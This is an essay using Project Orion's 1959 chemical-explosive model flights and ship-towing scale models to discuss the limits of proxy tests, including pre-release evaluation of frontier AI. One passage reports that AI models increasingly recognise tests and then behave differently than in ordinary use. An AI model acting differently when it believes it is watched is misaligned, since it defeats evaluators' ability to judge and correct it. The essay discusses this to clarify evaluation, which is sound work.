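# Proxy tests and extrapolation: Project Orion's chemical-explosive models and the evaluation of frontier AI

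## Project Orion, AI evaluations and the idea of a proxy test

A proxy test is a test of one thing that people use to draw conclusions about another, usually because the other is too large, costly, dangerous or distant to test directly. Doctors, for example, measure blood pressure to help estimate a patient's risk of stroke. Project Orion, a United States study of a proposed spaceship propelled by nuclear explosions, relied on proxy tests from 1958 to 1965 because nobody could test the ship itself. The companies and governments that now try to judge the most capable AI models are in a similar position. They give a model questions and tasks under controlled conditions, and infer from the results what it will do later, with users they don't know and on tasks that nobody specified in advance.

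### How an Orion ship would have worked

An ordinary rocket heats gas inside an engine and throws it out at the back. The engine has to survive the heat, which limits how fast the gas can leave (the exhaust velocity). The physicist Freeman Dyson (1965), in *Death of a Project*, put the limit at about 4 kilometres per second for chemical rockets and 8 for rockets that heat their gas with a nuclear reactor. This matters because a rocket's starting weight grows exponentially with the change of speed its mission needs. Each time the required change goes up by one exhaust velocity, the starting weight roughly triples, so five such increases multiply it more than a hundredfold.

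Orion's designers moved the source of energy outside the ship. J. C. Nance, then the project's director, described the cycle in *Nuclear Pulse Propulsion* (1964). The ship would carry a large number of small nuclear explosives, called pulse units. Machinery would eject one, and it would explode some distance below the ship. Part of the debris would strike the pusher plate, a heavy plate at the ship's base, and drive it upward. Shock absorbers between the plate and the rest of the ship would spread the blow over time, so the crew would feel an acceleration of only a few g (a few times Earth's surface gravity). Within one or two seconds the plate would return to its resting position, ready for the next explosion. To reach a higher speed, the crew would use more units.

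Orion's engineers argued that the ship would survive the bombs, though most people's first thought was that it would be destroyed. Nance repeated one space official's impression that "you set off one big bomb and the whole shebang blows up". The engineers expected the debris from each explosion to press on the plate for well under a thousandth of a second, too little time for heat to soak in. Nance compared this to flicking a hot coal off a rug without burning a finger. He reported that in experiments ordinary aluminium and steel had withstood surface temperatures above 80,000 kelvin for similarly short times with only slight ablation, the loss of surface material to hot gas. Over a whole mission, the contact might add up to less than a second.

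Stanislaw Ulam and a colleague at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory described the idea of a bomb-propelled vehicle in 1955. Work on a practical version began in the spring of 1958 at General Atomic, a division of General Dynamics in San Diego, in response to the first Soviet satellites. Theodore Taylor, who had come from Los Alamos, led the project. ARPA, the Defense Department's agency for advanced research, funded it first. The Air Force took over in 1960, and NASA added a small study contract in 1963. The project had cost about $10 million when work stopped in January 1965.

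Nobody ever built an Orion ship. A full test would have required the ship, a stock of nuclear explosives and somewhere to set them off, and Dyson recalled estimates that a finished system would cost a few billion dollars. In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which meant an Orion could not legally fly. Dyson said fear also counted against the project, because a responsible official who thought of Orion would imagine a shipload of bombs exploding at once and destroying half of Florida.

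So the engineers worked with substitutes. Nance estimated that about half of the effort went into experiments and half into calculation, and the experiments he described used chemical explosives in place of nuclear ones. The team used them to throw hot gas at samples of plate material, to deliver mechanical blows to scaled parts and, in 1959, to fly small models. Well-placed people have since disagreed about how much this work established. Dyson, who had worked on Orion, claimed "a rather firm technical basis" for believing that such ships could fly. In *Project Orion*, a review of a book on the project's history, Kantrowitz (2002) wrote that the project "was never allowed to progress to any meaningful test". Dyson's claim calls for some caution because he was writing about the end of a project he had loved, and Nance himself thought the ablation problem needed more experiments before anyone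 could call it resolved. Still, the two verdicts do not strictly conflict, because tests of parts and substitutes can support a belief about a whole ship without being a test of one.

### What an AI evaluation measures

An AI evaluation is a systematic assessment of a model's performance, capabilities, weaknesses or likely effects, before or after its release. This definition is close to the one in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts. A common form is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a score. Another is red-teaming, in which people or programs try to make the model misbehave. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers use evaluation results to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold that calls for stronger safeguards. Developers sometimes also delay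 a release or restrict access because of the results.

Some evaluations measure capability, meaning what a model can do when it is well equipped and tries. Others measure propensity, meaning what it is inclined to do in given circumstances. The two are easy to confuse. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) describes a system with strong communication skills and little tendency to manipulate. The system is less likely to succeed at persuasion, so a tester who saw only its score could wrongly conclude that it lacked the skill. A tester could also wrongly assume that a model is inclined to do whatever it can do, when a model that can write malicious software may never do so unasked.

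Capabilities and propensities also need different statistical models. More capability is normally better, because a model is more likely to succeed the further its ability exceeds a task's difficulty. A propensity can be too weak or too strong for a task. An assistant with no aversion to risk will gamble with a client's savings, while one with too much will never recommend anything. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* therefore gives a task a lower and an upper bound, and success is most likely when the system's propensity falls between them. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) extends the method to more traits, using a scale from −3 to +3.

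The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI lists capabilities, such as skill at cyberattack, and propensities, such as lawlessness or misalignment with human intent, as separate sources of risk, according to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Developers have so far tested capabilities more than propensities. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a safety assessment of a programming model, compares the model with human experts and rival models on several capability tests. As a first step in assessing propensities, it measures only how often the model contradicts what it has learned, a failure of honesty.

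Neither sort of score measures risk, which depends on how likely and how severe a harm is. Ziosi and colleagues make this point about capability assessments, and add that developers have little guidance on how to use the scores to estimate risk. A score may not predict ordinary performance either. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) observes that organisations have limited time before they put a system to work, so their tests cover only some of the tasks it will meet. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term "evaluation gap" for the difference between results before release and behaviour in the world. In one study it cites, researchers adjusted language models to sound warm. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, while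 their benchmark scores stayed about the same.

### Target, extrapolation and five gaps

The target of a proxy test is the system the tester wants to learn about, together with the conditions it will face. Orion's target was a ship in flight after hundreds of explosions, which is harder to learn about than a ship on a stand. An AI evaluator's target is a model with whatever tools, instructions and users it will have after release.

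Extrapolation means drawing a conclusion about conditions outside the tested range. Suppose a plate survives pressures of 1 unit and 3 units. A pressure of 2 units is inside that range, but 30 is outside it, so concluding that the plate would survive 30 requires some further reason to think that nothing new happens between 3 and 30.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, describes safety evaluation in similar terms, as an inference from test performance to behaviour under conditions the test did not cover. Kaur asks for enough trials, test inputs that resemble real use, and evidence that a pass reflects a general property of the model rather than skill at that particular test. Comparing AI evaluations with Orion requires slightly finer categories, because a proxy can differ from its target in five ways.

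1. Size. The Orion team struck scaled-down samples of plate and shock absorber to learn about an engine some 10 metres across. AI developers train small models and use scaling laws, fitted formulas that relate performance to size, data and computing power, to forecast a large model before they train it.

2. Energy source or task content. Orion's experimenters used chemical explosives, although nuclear ones release in the range of a million times as much energy, the figure in *A Brief History of Project Orion*, a Florida Atlantic University thesis. An evaluator who wants to know whether a model could help to make a weapon cannot safely have it do so, and sets a harmless task that seems to call for the same skills.

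3. Test conditions. The 1959 models rose through air close to the ground, whereas the later designs were for a ship that would do its work in space. Evaluators, as Ziosi and colleagues note, may give a model less computing time, fewer attempts and poorer tools than its eventual users will.

4. Number of trials. The most successful of the 1959 flights used six charges, and one early design for a full ship needed about 800 explosions to reach orbit. Kaur calculates that a clean result on 520 prompts barely helps to tell a model that gives a harmful answer once in 1,000 requests from one that does so once in 2,000.

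5. Behaviour of the thing tested. Repeated blows can weaken metal, so the plate that meets the last explosion of a voyage may respond differently from the fresh one in the laboratory. AI models increasingly identify some tasks as tests, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and then act differently from how they would in ordinary use.

The two cases differ most on the fifth gap. Metal fatigue depends on the load, not on whether someone is testing the steel, so an engineer can measure it by striking the same sample repeatedly. An AI model's response to being tested can change the result, so repeating the test may repeat the error.

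Most proxy tests differ from real conditions in several ways, and addressing one difference may not help with another. A hundred more flights of a chemical model would have helped the Orion team estimate how often the ejection machinery jams, but would not have shown them what nuclear debris does to steel. Similarly, doubling the number of questions in a benchmark makes the score more precise, but if the questions do not resemble real requests, the added precision does not help evaluators predict how a model will handle those requests.

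### Where the comparison stops

The comparison between Orion and AI is an analogy that helps distinguish kinds of inference, but it is not evidence about AI. The success or failure of Orion's experiments gives no reason to trust an AI benchmark more or less.

The comparison's main limit is that Orion had a physical theory linking model to ship. The same laws of motion and equations for gas and metal apply to both, so engineers could use them to work out which features of a test had to match the target and which hardly mattered. Experiments could also reveal the engineers' errors. Nance wrote that the team built computer programs and other methods of prediction, checked them against experiments whenever possible, and modified them as required.

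AI developers have fitted trends instead. Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, grants that deep learning, the technique behind current models, has regularities that support prediction, such as the tendency of performance to improve with more computing power. But these predictions typically hold only in closely related settings, while physical theories apply well beyond the settings where people first worked them out. The gravity that pulls a stone to the ground, for example, also keeps the Moon in its orbit. Nguyen points out that a neural network is software, so code and mathematics specify it completely, without the usual gap between an object and its description. This should give AI an advantage over physics, but the networks are too complicated for anyone to derive much of their behaviour from that specification.

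Orion's theory was strong on momentum but weak on ablation, which makes the contrast with AI evaluation less sharp. Nance admitted that a lack of understanding of ablation held the designs back, and hoped that more experience would show some of the barriers to be imaginary. But he acknowledged that "nature may conspire against us when we try to push her". On ablation, the Orion engineers were much closer to today's evaluators, because they had measurements over the range they could reach and an incomplete account of what lay beyond it.

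## What the 1959 flying models did and showed

The Orion team flew its models from a hillside on Point Loma in San Diego. Brian Dunne, the project's experimental director, ran the tests, and Jerry Astl, a Czech refugee scientist, made the explosive devices. The models were about a metre across and weighed about 300 pounds (136 kilograms). They had an aluminium pusher plate, shock absorbers, and a system for storing, delivering and firing the charges (Day and Nance, 1965, *Nuclear Pulse Propulsion (Orion) Technical Status Summary and Ground-Oriented Development Plan*). According to *Experiments with Bomb-Propelled Spaceship Models* (Dyson, 1972), each charge contained two pounds of chemical explosive, and the models ejected five charges per second.

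The team also tested models one explosion at a time. Archive film catalogued by CriticalPast shows technicians hanging a model from a tower, setting off a charge beneath it and taking it away for inspection. Orion Drive's *History of Project Orion*, a timeline that gives no sources, dates the first model tests to February 1959, before the government contract covered them. An amendment of 19 June then required a free-flying model. Free flight was much harder for the machinery to achieve than the tower tests, because it had to deliver each new charge to the right place under a moving vehicle.

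Several models failed. Dyson remembered Saturdays when a "weird-looking object" rose briefly from the stand and blew itself to pieces, and he kept a bag of the aluminium splinters in his desk. According to a 1976 article in the San Diego Reader, based largely on an interview with Dunne, the first two models broke up in flight and the third flew.

Dyson missed the successful flight because he had returned to Princeton in September 1959. The physicist Jeremy Bernstein, another project member, writes in *Reflections on Project Orion* (2020) that the model "flew beautifully", but he had also left by then. The closest thing to an eyewitness report is a letter that Dunne sent to Dyson within days of the flight. Dunne wrote that six charges had gone off with "unprecedented roar and precision", that the parachute had opened exactly at the top of the climb, and that the model had floated down undamaged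 in front of the blockhouse. He believed that five movie cameras had recorded the flight, and the team was planning a champagne party.

### Charges, height and date

When he wrote the letter, Dunne did not yet know how high the model had gone. He reported that Ted Taylor, watching from the hillside, had guessed about 100 metres "by eyeball triangulation". Dyson left out that sentence when he published the letter in 1972, but restored it in his later memoir, which American Heritage (1980) excerpted. General Atomic's own papers give a lower figure. Day and Nance reported five charges and about 200 feet, as did Nance, Burke and Woodcock (1965) in *Orion Space Propulsion (Technical Status and Mission Potential)*, at a symposium a few days earlier. The newspaper's figure was 100 feet. Much later Dyson told an interviewer that the model had gone "a few hundred feet up", as quoted in eTeknix's *US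 Developed a Spaceship Propelled by Nukes in the 1950s*.

| Account | Charges | Height |
|---|---|---|
| Dunne's letter of 1959, in Dyson and American Heritage | Six | Unknown at the time; Taylor guessed 100 m (about 330 ft) |
| Day and Nance; Nance and colleagues | Five | About 200 ft (61 m) |
| San Diego Reader | Not given | 100 ft (30 m) |
| Dyson's later interview, in eTeknix | Not given | "A few hundred feet" |

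The best supported of these heights is 200 feet, although the two papers from 1965 count as one source because Nance worked on both and the passages match almost word for word. Day and Nance cite Dunne's technical report on the model from August 1961. By then, Dunne could have worked out the height from the films. Day and Nance were also arguing for further development of Orion, so they had no obvious motive to understate the height. Taylor guessed by judging an angle and a distance by eye, which can easily make a height estimate wrong by half.

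The number of charges is harder to settle. Dunne was there and wrote about it immediately, so six charges is probably right for the flight he described. But both 1965 papers mention "altitudes" in the plural, so they may refer to another flight, or to several.

The date of the flight is uncertain. Dyson gave it as 12 November 1959, a Thursday, but Dunne wrote in a letter that it took place "last Saturday". Dyson may have taken his date from the top of the letter, in which case the model flew on 7 November. If he misremembered, it could have flown on 14 November, also a Saturday.

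### What the models were for

Dyson describes four jobs that the team had to do to prove its claims: calculate what the bomb's gas would do to the pusher plate, check the calculations with gas jets driven by explosives, draw up full engineering designs, and, last, fly the models. He writes that these were not true scale models, because no chemical explosive comes near the ratio of power to mass in a nuclear explosion. They were meant to show that a vehicle with the same main components as the ship, "in rudimentary form", could be made to function correctly.

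That is a claim about what is possible, so one good flight is enough to support it. Earlier wrecks do not count against it, just as early crashes do not show that aeroplanes cannot fly. One flight is little evidence of how often such a vehicle would fail, which is a separate question. The claim was still worth testing, because a plate that survives a blow on a test stand and an ejector that works on a bench might not work together when each explosion shakes the machinery that has to deliver the next charge.

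The model's ejector was rudimentary, though. It threw out two-pound charges, while the ship's would have had to throw out bombs weighing about a ton, at a few hundred feet per second, once or twice every second. Dyson reports that the ship's ejector proved harder for the engineers than the shock absorbers, which the team had not expected. The flights showed that an ejector and a pusher plate could work together, but they left most of the difficulty of building the full-size ejector unresolved.

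The films also had some value as persuasion. According to the San Diego Reader, they made Wernher von Braun, the leading American designer of chemical rockets, interested enough to ask for figures. But the successful flight came after the government had decided against nuclear propulsion for the civilian space programme, which Dyson dates to the summer of 1959 in the memoir that American Heritage quotes. When Dyson left in September, he had only seen models fail, yet he already considered the technical feasibility of the concept "clearly established". His belief must have rested mainly on the calculations and the other experiments.

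### Five pulses and eight hundred

The height of the flight gives a rough idea of the model's speed. An object that coasts upward to a height *h* must start with a speed of √(2*gh*), where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. For 200 feet, this is about 35 metres per second, roughly the speed of a car on a motorway. This calculation ignores air resistance and assumes the model gained all its speed at once, although the charges took about a second to go off. The other reported heights give speeds between 24 and 44 metres per second.

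An Orion ship was meant to travel at around twenty miles (32 kilometres) per second, according to a foreword by Dyson that Bernstein published. That is more than 900 times the model's speed. Kinetic energy increases with the square of speed, so each kilogram of the ship would have had more than 800,000 times the kinetic energy of each kilogram of the model.

The model and the full ship were much closer in the speed that each explosion added. To send a model to 200 feet with five charges, each charge has to add about 8 metres per second, allowing for the speed lost to gravity between charges. Dyson's son George writes, in a preface to his history of the project reproduced by Mediamatic, that each of the early explosions would have added about 20 miles per hour, or 9 metres per second, to the full ship's speed. Conditions at the plate would still have been very different, because similar gains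 in speed do not imply similar heat or pressure.

Most of the gap in speed therefore comes from the number of pushes, since the model received five or six and the ship would have received about 800 on its climb to orbit. This difference matters a great deal for General Atomic's strongest claim about the flights, which concerned stability.

### How much stability a short flight can show

Day and Nance wrote that the team built and flew the model "to demonstrate inherent system stability". A vehicle is inherently stable if it settles down after a disturbance without anyone steering it. Taken literally, the phrase describes only an aim, but a reader could easily think it also reports a result.

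An Orion's charges never explode exactly under the centre of the plate, so each one pushes the plate a little sideways and tilts it. If the plate is still swinging when the next charge explodes, that push is likely to be off-centre too. Depending on the timing, it may reduce the swing or add to it.

Suppose, as a simplification, that each pulse multiplies the swing by a fixed factor. If the factor is 2, the swing is 32 times as large after five pulses, and the model would almost certainly tumble. If the factor is 1.01, the swing grows by only 5 per cent over five pulses, too little to distinguish on film from the ordinary variation between charges. Yet after 800 pulses it would be nearly 2,900 times its original size. With a factor of 0.99, it would have died away almost completely. Nobody could tell from the Point Loma flight whether the factor was 1.01 or 0.99, though a ship would shake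 itself to pieces with the first and reach orbit with the second.

The flight did provide evidence against violent instability. A model that veered badly would probably not have climbed cleanly, opened its parachute at the top, and landed in front of the blockhouse. This was useful because people who heard of the idea could reasonably suspect that anything propelled by explosions would flip over at once.

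The model's shock absorbers also gave it an advantage over the ship that General Atomic later designed. They were dissipative: they turned much of the energy of each blow into heat, which probably helped to calm sideways swinging as well. *Stability Study of Nuclear Pulse Propulsion (Orion) Engine System* (David, 1965) describes the later engine's shock absorbers as essentially non-dissipative. They would store the energy of each blow and give it back, so that the plate kept bouncing in time with the explosions. A steady flight by the model is therefore weak evidence that a ship with the later shock absorbers would fly steadily.

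### The stability study of 1965

David's study is dated 30 April 1965, when the project was closing down, more than five years after the flight. By its standard, which the flight could not have met, the engine counts as stable only if sideways and tilting swings do not build up to a harmful level after a large number of explosions.

David and three colleagues studied a 500-ton vehicle with an engine 10 metres across. They treated the vehicle as three masses joined by two springs: the pusher plate, a platform between the two stages of shock absorber, and the rest of the ship. For simplicity, they let the masses move in a single plane. They argued that this made the test harsher, because all the errors then fell along the same line instead of partly spreading in different directions.

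They planned to simulate a long run of explosions on an analog computer, a machine that represents moving parts with electrical voltages. The strength, position and angle of each explosion would vary at random. The simulation would also carry errors forward from one cycle to the next, because this feedback determines whether swings grow or fade. For example, if the ship was tilting when it fired a charge, the charge would go off in the wrong place, and the plate might have moved sideways by then.

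They never ran that simulation, because they lacked the time and money to program it. They did test repeated blows straight along the ship's axis, and found that the motion had not deteriorated appreciably after the fifth blow, even when every blow was at the upper or lower limit of permitted strength. For sideways and tilting motion, they could simulate only one explosion at a time.

So they made an estimate by starting the plate moving sideways at 15 feet per second and tilting at 2 radians per second, giving it one normal push from below, and comparing its motion at the end of the cycle with its motion at the start. The sideways motion had slowed considerably, but the plate's angle of tilt was sometimes larger because sideways motion and tilting affected each other. David concluded that it was "quite difficult to predict" whether this version of the engine would be stable.

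The group then looked for a fix. Making the second spring 50% stiffer did little, as did doubling the damping (the resistance that drains energy from an oscillation) in the first spring. Raising the damping of the tilting motion to five times its original value helped enough that David called the system "definitely stable".

David thought this much damping was realistic. General Atomic had earlier tested a small shock absorber with an explosive-driven plate, and it had shown much more damping than the group had assumed for the engine. But the simulation matched that experiment well only for motion along the axis. To reproduce the sideways motion, the group had to cut one stiffness value from 1,500 to 550, and they found no satisfactory explanation for the difference other than faults in the test apparatus.

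The study concludes that the engine would probably be stable with more damping, but that its stability "could not be proven definitely". David wanted the full simulation run for both a loaded and an empty ship, since an Orion would grow lighter as it used up its bombs. The study's references do not include Dunne's report on the flying model. The engineers who knew most about the problem checked their equations against a laboratory test of one component, and apparently saw nothing useful in the Point Loma flights.

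In a paper dated the next day, Day and Nance also listed stability among the major technical problem areas, a few pages before describing the model flown to demonstrate it. Their development plan called for about 800 nuclear charges for each engine tested in orbit, and a few thousand for the final trials. Less of that testing would have been needed if five chemical charges had settled the question of stability.

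### Later retellings

Later writers have often claimed more for the flights. In the mildest case, the San Diego Reader and Bernstein both call the model a scale model, though Dyson said it was not a true one. The term suggests to most readers that a larger version would behave the same way.

Up-Ship (2012), a blog on aerospace history, says that General Atomic built the vehicle "to prove the principle of propulsion via discrete detonations". This is fair if the principle is only that a string of explosions can push a vehicle upward without destroying it. The writer David Darling goes further in his online article on Project Orion, saying that the November flight "demonstrated that impulsive flight could be stable". His claim is defensible because he wrote "could" and one vehicle did fly steadily for about a second of thrust, but it will mislead readers who take it to be about the Orion ship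 itself.

The boldest version comes from a caption to a copy of the film, where roidroid (2011), in *All Videos by roidroid*, writes that the launch helped to prove "the validity of the design". The caption lists the model's weight as 105 kilograms and its height as 105 metres, so at least one of the numbers may be wrong. More importantly, there was hardly a design to validate in 1959. Taylor had proposed a 4,000-ton ship, but Day and Nance write that the team put little effort into complete engine designs until 1961, when it knew enough to estimate weights and performance. The 10-metre engine, which General Atomic was still trying to prove stable in 1965, came out of mission studies that began four years after the flight.

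## When a small model behaves like a large one

Dyson denied that the vehicles flown at Point Loma were true scale models. In engineering, a true scale model is similar to its target, meaning that both obey the same equations with the same values of certain dimensionless numbers. An engineer can then use a measurement on the model to calculate the corresponding figure for the target. Without similarity, the measurement may still be useful, but connecting it to the target requires some other argument.

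### Shape, motion and force

A small model can have the same shape as a large one and still behave differently, as Galileo explained in 1638. In *Physically Similar Systems*, a history of the idea, the philosopher Susan Sterrett quotes his remark that nature could not make a giant ten times the height of a man without greatly thickening the bones. A giant with a man's proportions would be ten times as tall, as wide and as deep, so he would weigh 1,000 times as much. His leg bones would have only 100 times the cross-section, so each square centimetre would carry ten times the load.

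Heller (2011), in *Scale effects in physical hydraulic engineering models*, distinguishes three kinds of similarity. Geometric similarity means that every length in the model is smaller by the same factor. Kinematic similarity also requires times, speeds and accelerations to keep constant ratios to those of the target, so that things move along paths of the same shape. Dynamic similarity further requires the ratio between any two forces to be the same in the model as in the target. If friction is a tenth of the weight in the target, for example, it must be a tenth of the weight in the model. The giant is geometrically similar to a man but not dynamically similar, because his weight has grown faster than the strength of his bones.

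A ratio of two forces is a dimensionless number because the units cancel, so its value is the same in pounds or newtons. Engineers work out how many such numbers a problem involves using the Buckingham pi theorem, which the American physicist Edgar Buckingham made famous in 1914, although MIT OpenCourseWare credits Vaschy and Riabouchinsky with earlier versions. The theorem lets engineers rewrite a relation between *n* physical quantities as one between only *n* − *k* dimensionless numbers, where *k* is the number of basic units, such as the metre, the kilogram and the second, needed to measure the quantities. Buckingham wrote each dimensionless number as a Greek letter pi.

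Hanche-Olsen (2004) illustrates this with a pendulum. The time *t* of one swing depends on the length *λ*, gravity *g* and the widest angle *θ*. These four quantities involve two units (metres and seconds), which leaves two dimensionless numbers, *θ* and *t*√(*g*/*λ*). So *t* must equal √(*λ*/*g*) multiplied by a function of *θ*. The theorem does not give this function, but an experimenter can measure it on one pendulum and use it for all the others.

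Galileo had already used a relation of this kind to find the length of a string whose top is out of sight. In his example, a friend counts 20 swings of the long string while Galileo counts 240 swings of a thread one braccio long (roughly an arm's length). The long string swings 12 times more slowly, so it must be 12², or 144, braccia long.

### Towing a ship at one twenty-fifth of its size

A ship's resistance is the force needed to pull it through the water. It depends on the ship's speed *V* and length *L*, on gravity, and on the density and viscosity of the water. With the resistance itself, this makes six quantities in three basic units, so three dimensionless numbers remain:

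- The resistance coefficient is the resistance divided by ½*ρV*²*S*, where *ρ* is the water's density and *S* is the area of hull under water.
- The Froude number, *V*/√(*gL*), compares inertia with gravity and governs the waves that the ship makes.
- The Reynolds number, *VL*/*ν*, compares inertia with viscous friction. Here *ν* is the water's kinematic viscosity, its viscosity divided by its density.

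For hulls of the same shape, the resistance coefficient depends only on the Froude and Reynolds numbers, so a model that matched both would have the same coefficient as the ship. The theorem works only if the list of quantities is complete. An engineer who forgot viscosity would get only the Froude number and wrongly conclude that matching it was enough.

Matching both is practically impossible. De Jong's *Offshore Hydromechanics* lecture slides give the example of a ship 100 metres long travelling at 20 knots, which has a Reynolds number of about a billion. A 1:25 model is 4 metres long, and to make the same pattern of waves it must travel at a fifth of the ship's speed (because √25 is 5), or about 2 metres per second. But because the model is 25 times shorter and 5 times slower in the same water, its Reynolds number is 125 times too small.

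Matching the Reynolds number instead would require the model to travel at 25 times the ship's speed, more than 900 kilometres per hour. Heller mentions two other options, using a much less viscous liquid or strengthening gravity with a centrifuge. At this scale, the liquid would need 1/125 of water's viscosity, or the centrifuge would have to produce more than 15,000 g.

William Froude, the British engineer who gave the Froude number its name, got round the problem in the nineteenth century. He split resistance into friction and everything else, which is largely waves, and treated the two separately. In its modern form, as de Jong sets it out, the procedure has five steps:

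1. Tow the model at the ship's Froude number and measure its total resistance coefficient.
2. Calculate the model's friction coefficient from a standard formula, 0.075/(log₁₀*Re* − 2)², where *Re* is the Reynolds number.
3. Subtract the friction from the total to get a residual coefficient.
4. Assume that the ship has the same residual coefficient.
5. Calculate the ship's friction coefficient from its own Reynolds number, and add it.

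For the 100-metre ship, the formula gives a friction coefficient of 0.0031 for the model and 0.0015 for the ship. Suppose the towing test gives a total coefficient of 0.0045 for the model. Subtracting the model's friction leaves a residual of 0.0014, and adding the ship's friction gives a total of 0.0029 for the ship. Applying the model's total coefficient directly to the ship would overestimate its resistance by more than half.

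Froude had to overcome some justified doubt. The naval architect John Scott Russell had tested many small models and decided that they could not help him predict how large ships behave. The Admiralty then ran full-scale trials of HMS Greyhound, and Froude compared the measurements with those from his 1:16 model. Sterrett writes that the trials vindicated Froude's method.

Still, the method assumes that friction and waves do not affect each other, which is not quite true. Terziev, Tezdogan and Incecik (2022), in *Scale effects and full-scale ship hydrodynamics*, point out that the layer of slowed water along a hull changes thickness with the Reynolds number, which alters the waves. According to one theory from 1971, viscosity contributes up to 10% of wave resistance. Naval architects add an allowance to cover such errors. Depending on how they calculate each component, they can get thousands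 of different predictions of the power one ship needs, even though ship resistance is a problem with known equations and two main dimensionless numbers, and people have worked on it for about 150 years.

### Distorted models and changes of regime

Engineers sometimes deliberately give up geometric similarity and build a distorted model, which has different scales in different directions. Heller lists 1:800 horizontally and 1:100 vertically as typical for a river. At 1:800 throughout, a river 8 metres deep would become a sheet of water 1 centimetre deep, and friction with the bed would affect it far too much. With the distorted scale, the water is 8 centimetres deep. But the distorted model gets three-dimensional currents wrong, and engineers have to adjust the roughness of its bed until it agrees with measurements from the real river. Orion's engineers could not have corrected a model this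 way, because they had no ship to measure.

Distortion can also happen by mistake. If a wave-tank model at a scale of 1:25 uses the same material as the real structure, it will be 25 times too stiff for its size. Heller reports that this kind of error contributed to the failure of the Sines breakwater in Portugal.

A change of regime can cause larger errors. This happens when a dimensionless number passes a threshold and the behaviour changes in kind. De Jong gives the example of a cylinder in a current. At Reynolds numbers in the tens of thousands, its drag coefficient is about 1.2. Around 500,000, the flow close to the surface turns turbulent and the coefficient drops to 0.3, before rising to about 0.7. An engineer who had tested only slower flows would have measured steady values near 1.2, with no sign of the drop.

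Thresholds can also make a modeller's work easier. *Self-similarity and Reynolds number invariance in Froude modelling* (2016) gives the example of water flowing in pipes. Friction depends heavily on the Reynolds number while the flow is smooth, but once the flow is fully turbulent, friction depends only on how rough the pipe is relative to its width. A small pipe then gives the right friction factor even if its Reynolds number is far below that of the large one.

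Engineers can look for such thresholds with a scale series, in which they test the same model at several sizes. Heller and his colleagues generated waves by sending artificial landslides into water 40, 20 and 10 centimetres deep. The main waves at 40 and 20 centimetres agreed once scaled, but those at 10 centimetres were too low. The group concluded from seven such series that 20 centimetres was deep enough under typical laboratory conditions.

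The scale factor alone would have been a poor guide. In the same laboratory set-up, a 1:675 model satisfactorily reproduced the 1958 wave at Lituya Bay in Alaska, which destroyed forest up to 524 metres above the water. Yet going from 20 centimetres to 10, a factor of only two, was enough to spoil the result. Heller also admits that scale series have a weakness, because the largest model serves as the standard for the others and may have scale effects of its own.

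### What could carry over from an Orion model

The 1959 models differed from the ship most of all in their explosives. Chemical charges release much less energy than nuclear ones, which limits the speed of their debris, and that speed largely determines how hot the debris gets when the pusher plate stops it. Nance and colleagues expected about 120,000 kelvin at the plate of the engine they described in 1965, far hotter than anything the two-pound charges could produce. At such temperatures radiation carries much of the heat, so the ship's plate would have been heated differently from the models' plates. The flights therefore provided no evidence about surface heating or ablation on the ship.

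The chemical-explosive models also could not show how efficient an Orion would be. Efficiency means how much push the ship gets from each kilogram it throws away, which again depends on the speed of the debris. At Point Loma, each charge also sent a blast wave through the surrounding air, which pushed on the plate along with the explosion's own gas. In space, only material and radiation from the pulse unit would reach the plate.

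Operating in space became more important to Orion after the flights. According to Nance and colleagues, until 1963 General Atomic had considered only ships that would start their engines before reaching orbit, and believed that thrust would have to exceed weight. That year's NASA study introduced engines that would start in orbit, where a ship can accelerate with much less thrust. Even a military version that would start below orbit, after a boost from chemical rockets, had a planned thrust of only 0.55 times its weight. The Point Loma model climbed from a stand, so its thrust must have exceeded its weight. The flights therefore resembled the ship planned in 1965 less than the one planned in 1959.

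The order of events and the mechanical function were easier to carry over, because they depend on ratios that a small chemical machine can reproduce. One is the time between explosions divided by the time the plate takes to return. If this ratio is below 1, the next blow hits the plate before it has returned, whatever explosive is used.

The model fired five times a second and the later engine would have fired about once a second, but a small shock absorber can rebound faster than a large one, so the ratio of firing interval to rebound time could have been the same in both. Dyson describes the model, as do Nance and colleagues, but neither account gives its ratio. The successful flight implies that the model's timing was workable, but not that it matched the ship's.

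### Chemical substitutes for a nuclear blast

Chemical explosives have been much better substitutes for nuclear ones in studies of air blast. Close to an explosion, the blast depends heavily on what exploded. Farther out, the shock wave has swept up a mass of air much greater than that of the explosive, and its pressure depends almost entirely on the energy released, the distance and the state of the air. A large chemical explosion can therefore produce a distant blast similar to that of a nuclear one.

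Scientists have used conventional explosives as substitutes for nuclear ones since May 1945, when an American team set off about 100 tons in New Mexico as a calibration test for the first nuclear explosion. These substitutes became much more important after a 1963 treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere. Canada hosted a 500-ton explosion in 1964, and in 1965 the United States set off three more of that size on the Hawaiian island of Kahoʻolawe to study how blast affected ships. The largest test, in New Mexico in 1985, used more than 4,700 tons to test military equipment, including launchers for a planned missile.

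None of these explosions reproduced the nuclear radiation of a bomb. The blast at Kahoʻolawe tested a ship's structure and equipment, but not how well the ship would shield its crew from gamma rays. Craters were also harder to scale than air blast, and in 1960 experimenters in Nevada were already using chemical explosions to investigate apparent departures from the usual scaling rule.

Chemical explosives can substitute for a nuclear bomb for one purpose and fail for another. The ships at Kahoʻolawe were far enough from the explosion that the shock in the air was what mattered, but an Orion's plate would have been close enough for the bomb's debris to hit it. In a 1914 passage that Sterrett quotes, Buckingham defined two systems as physically similar only "as regards this relation". *Scale Modeling* (Sterrett, 2019) also treats similarity as holding for a particular kind of behaviour. For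 instance, a model that correctly predicts how heat spreads through a building may be no use for predicting what an earthquake will do to it.

Philosophers have often defined scale models more loosely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* introduces them as "down-sized or enlarged copies" of their targets. Sterrett objects that shrinking an object guarantees only geometric similarity. She also rejects Michael Weisberg's account, in which a model is similar to its target if they share enough features, with important features weighted more heavily.

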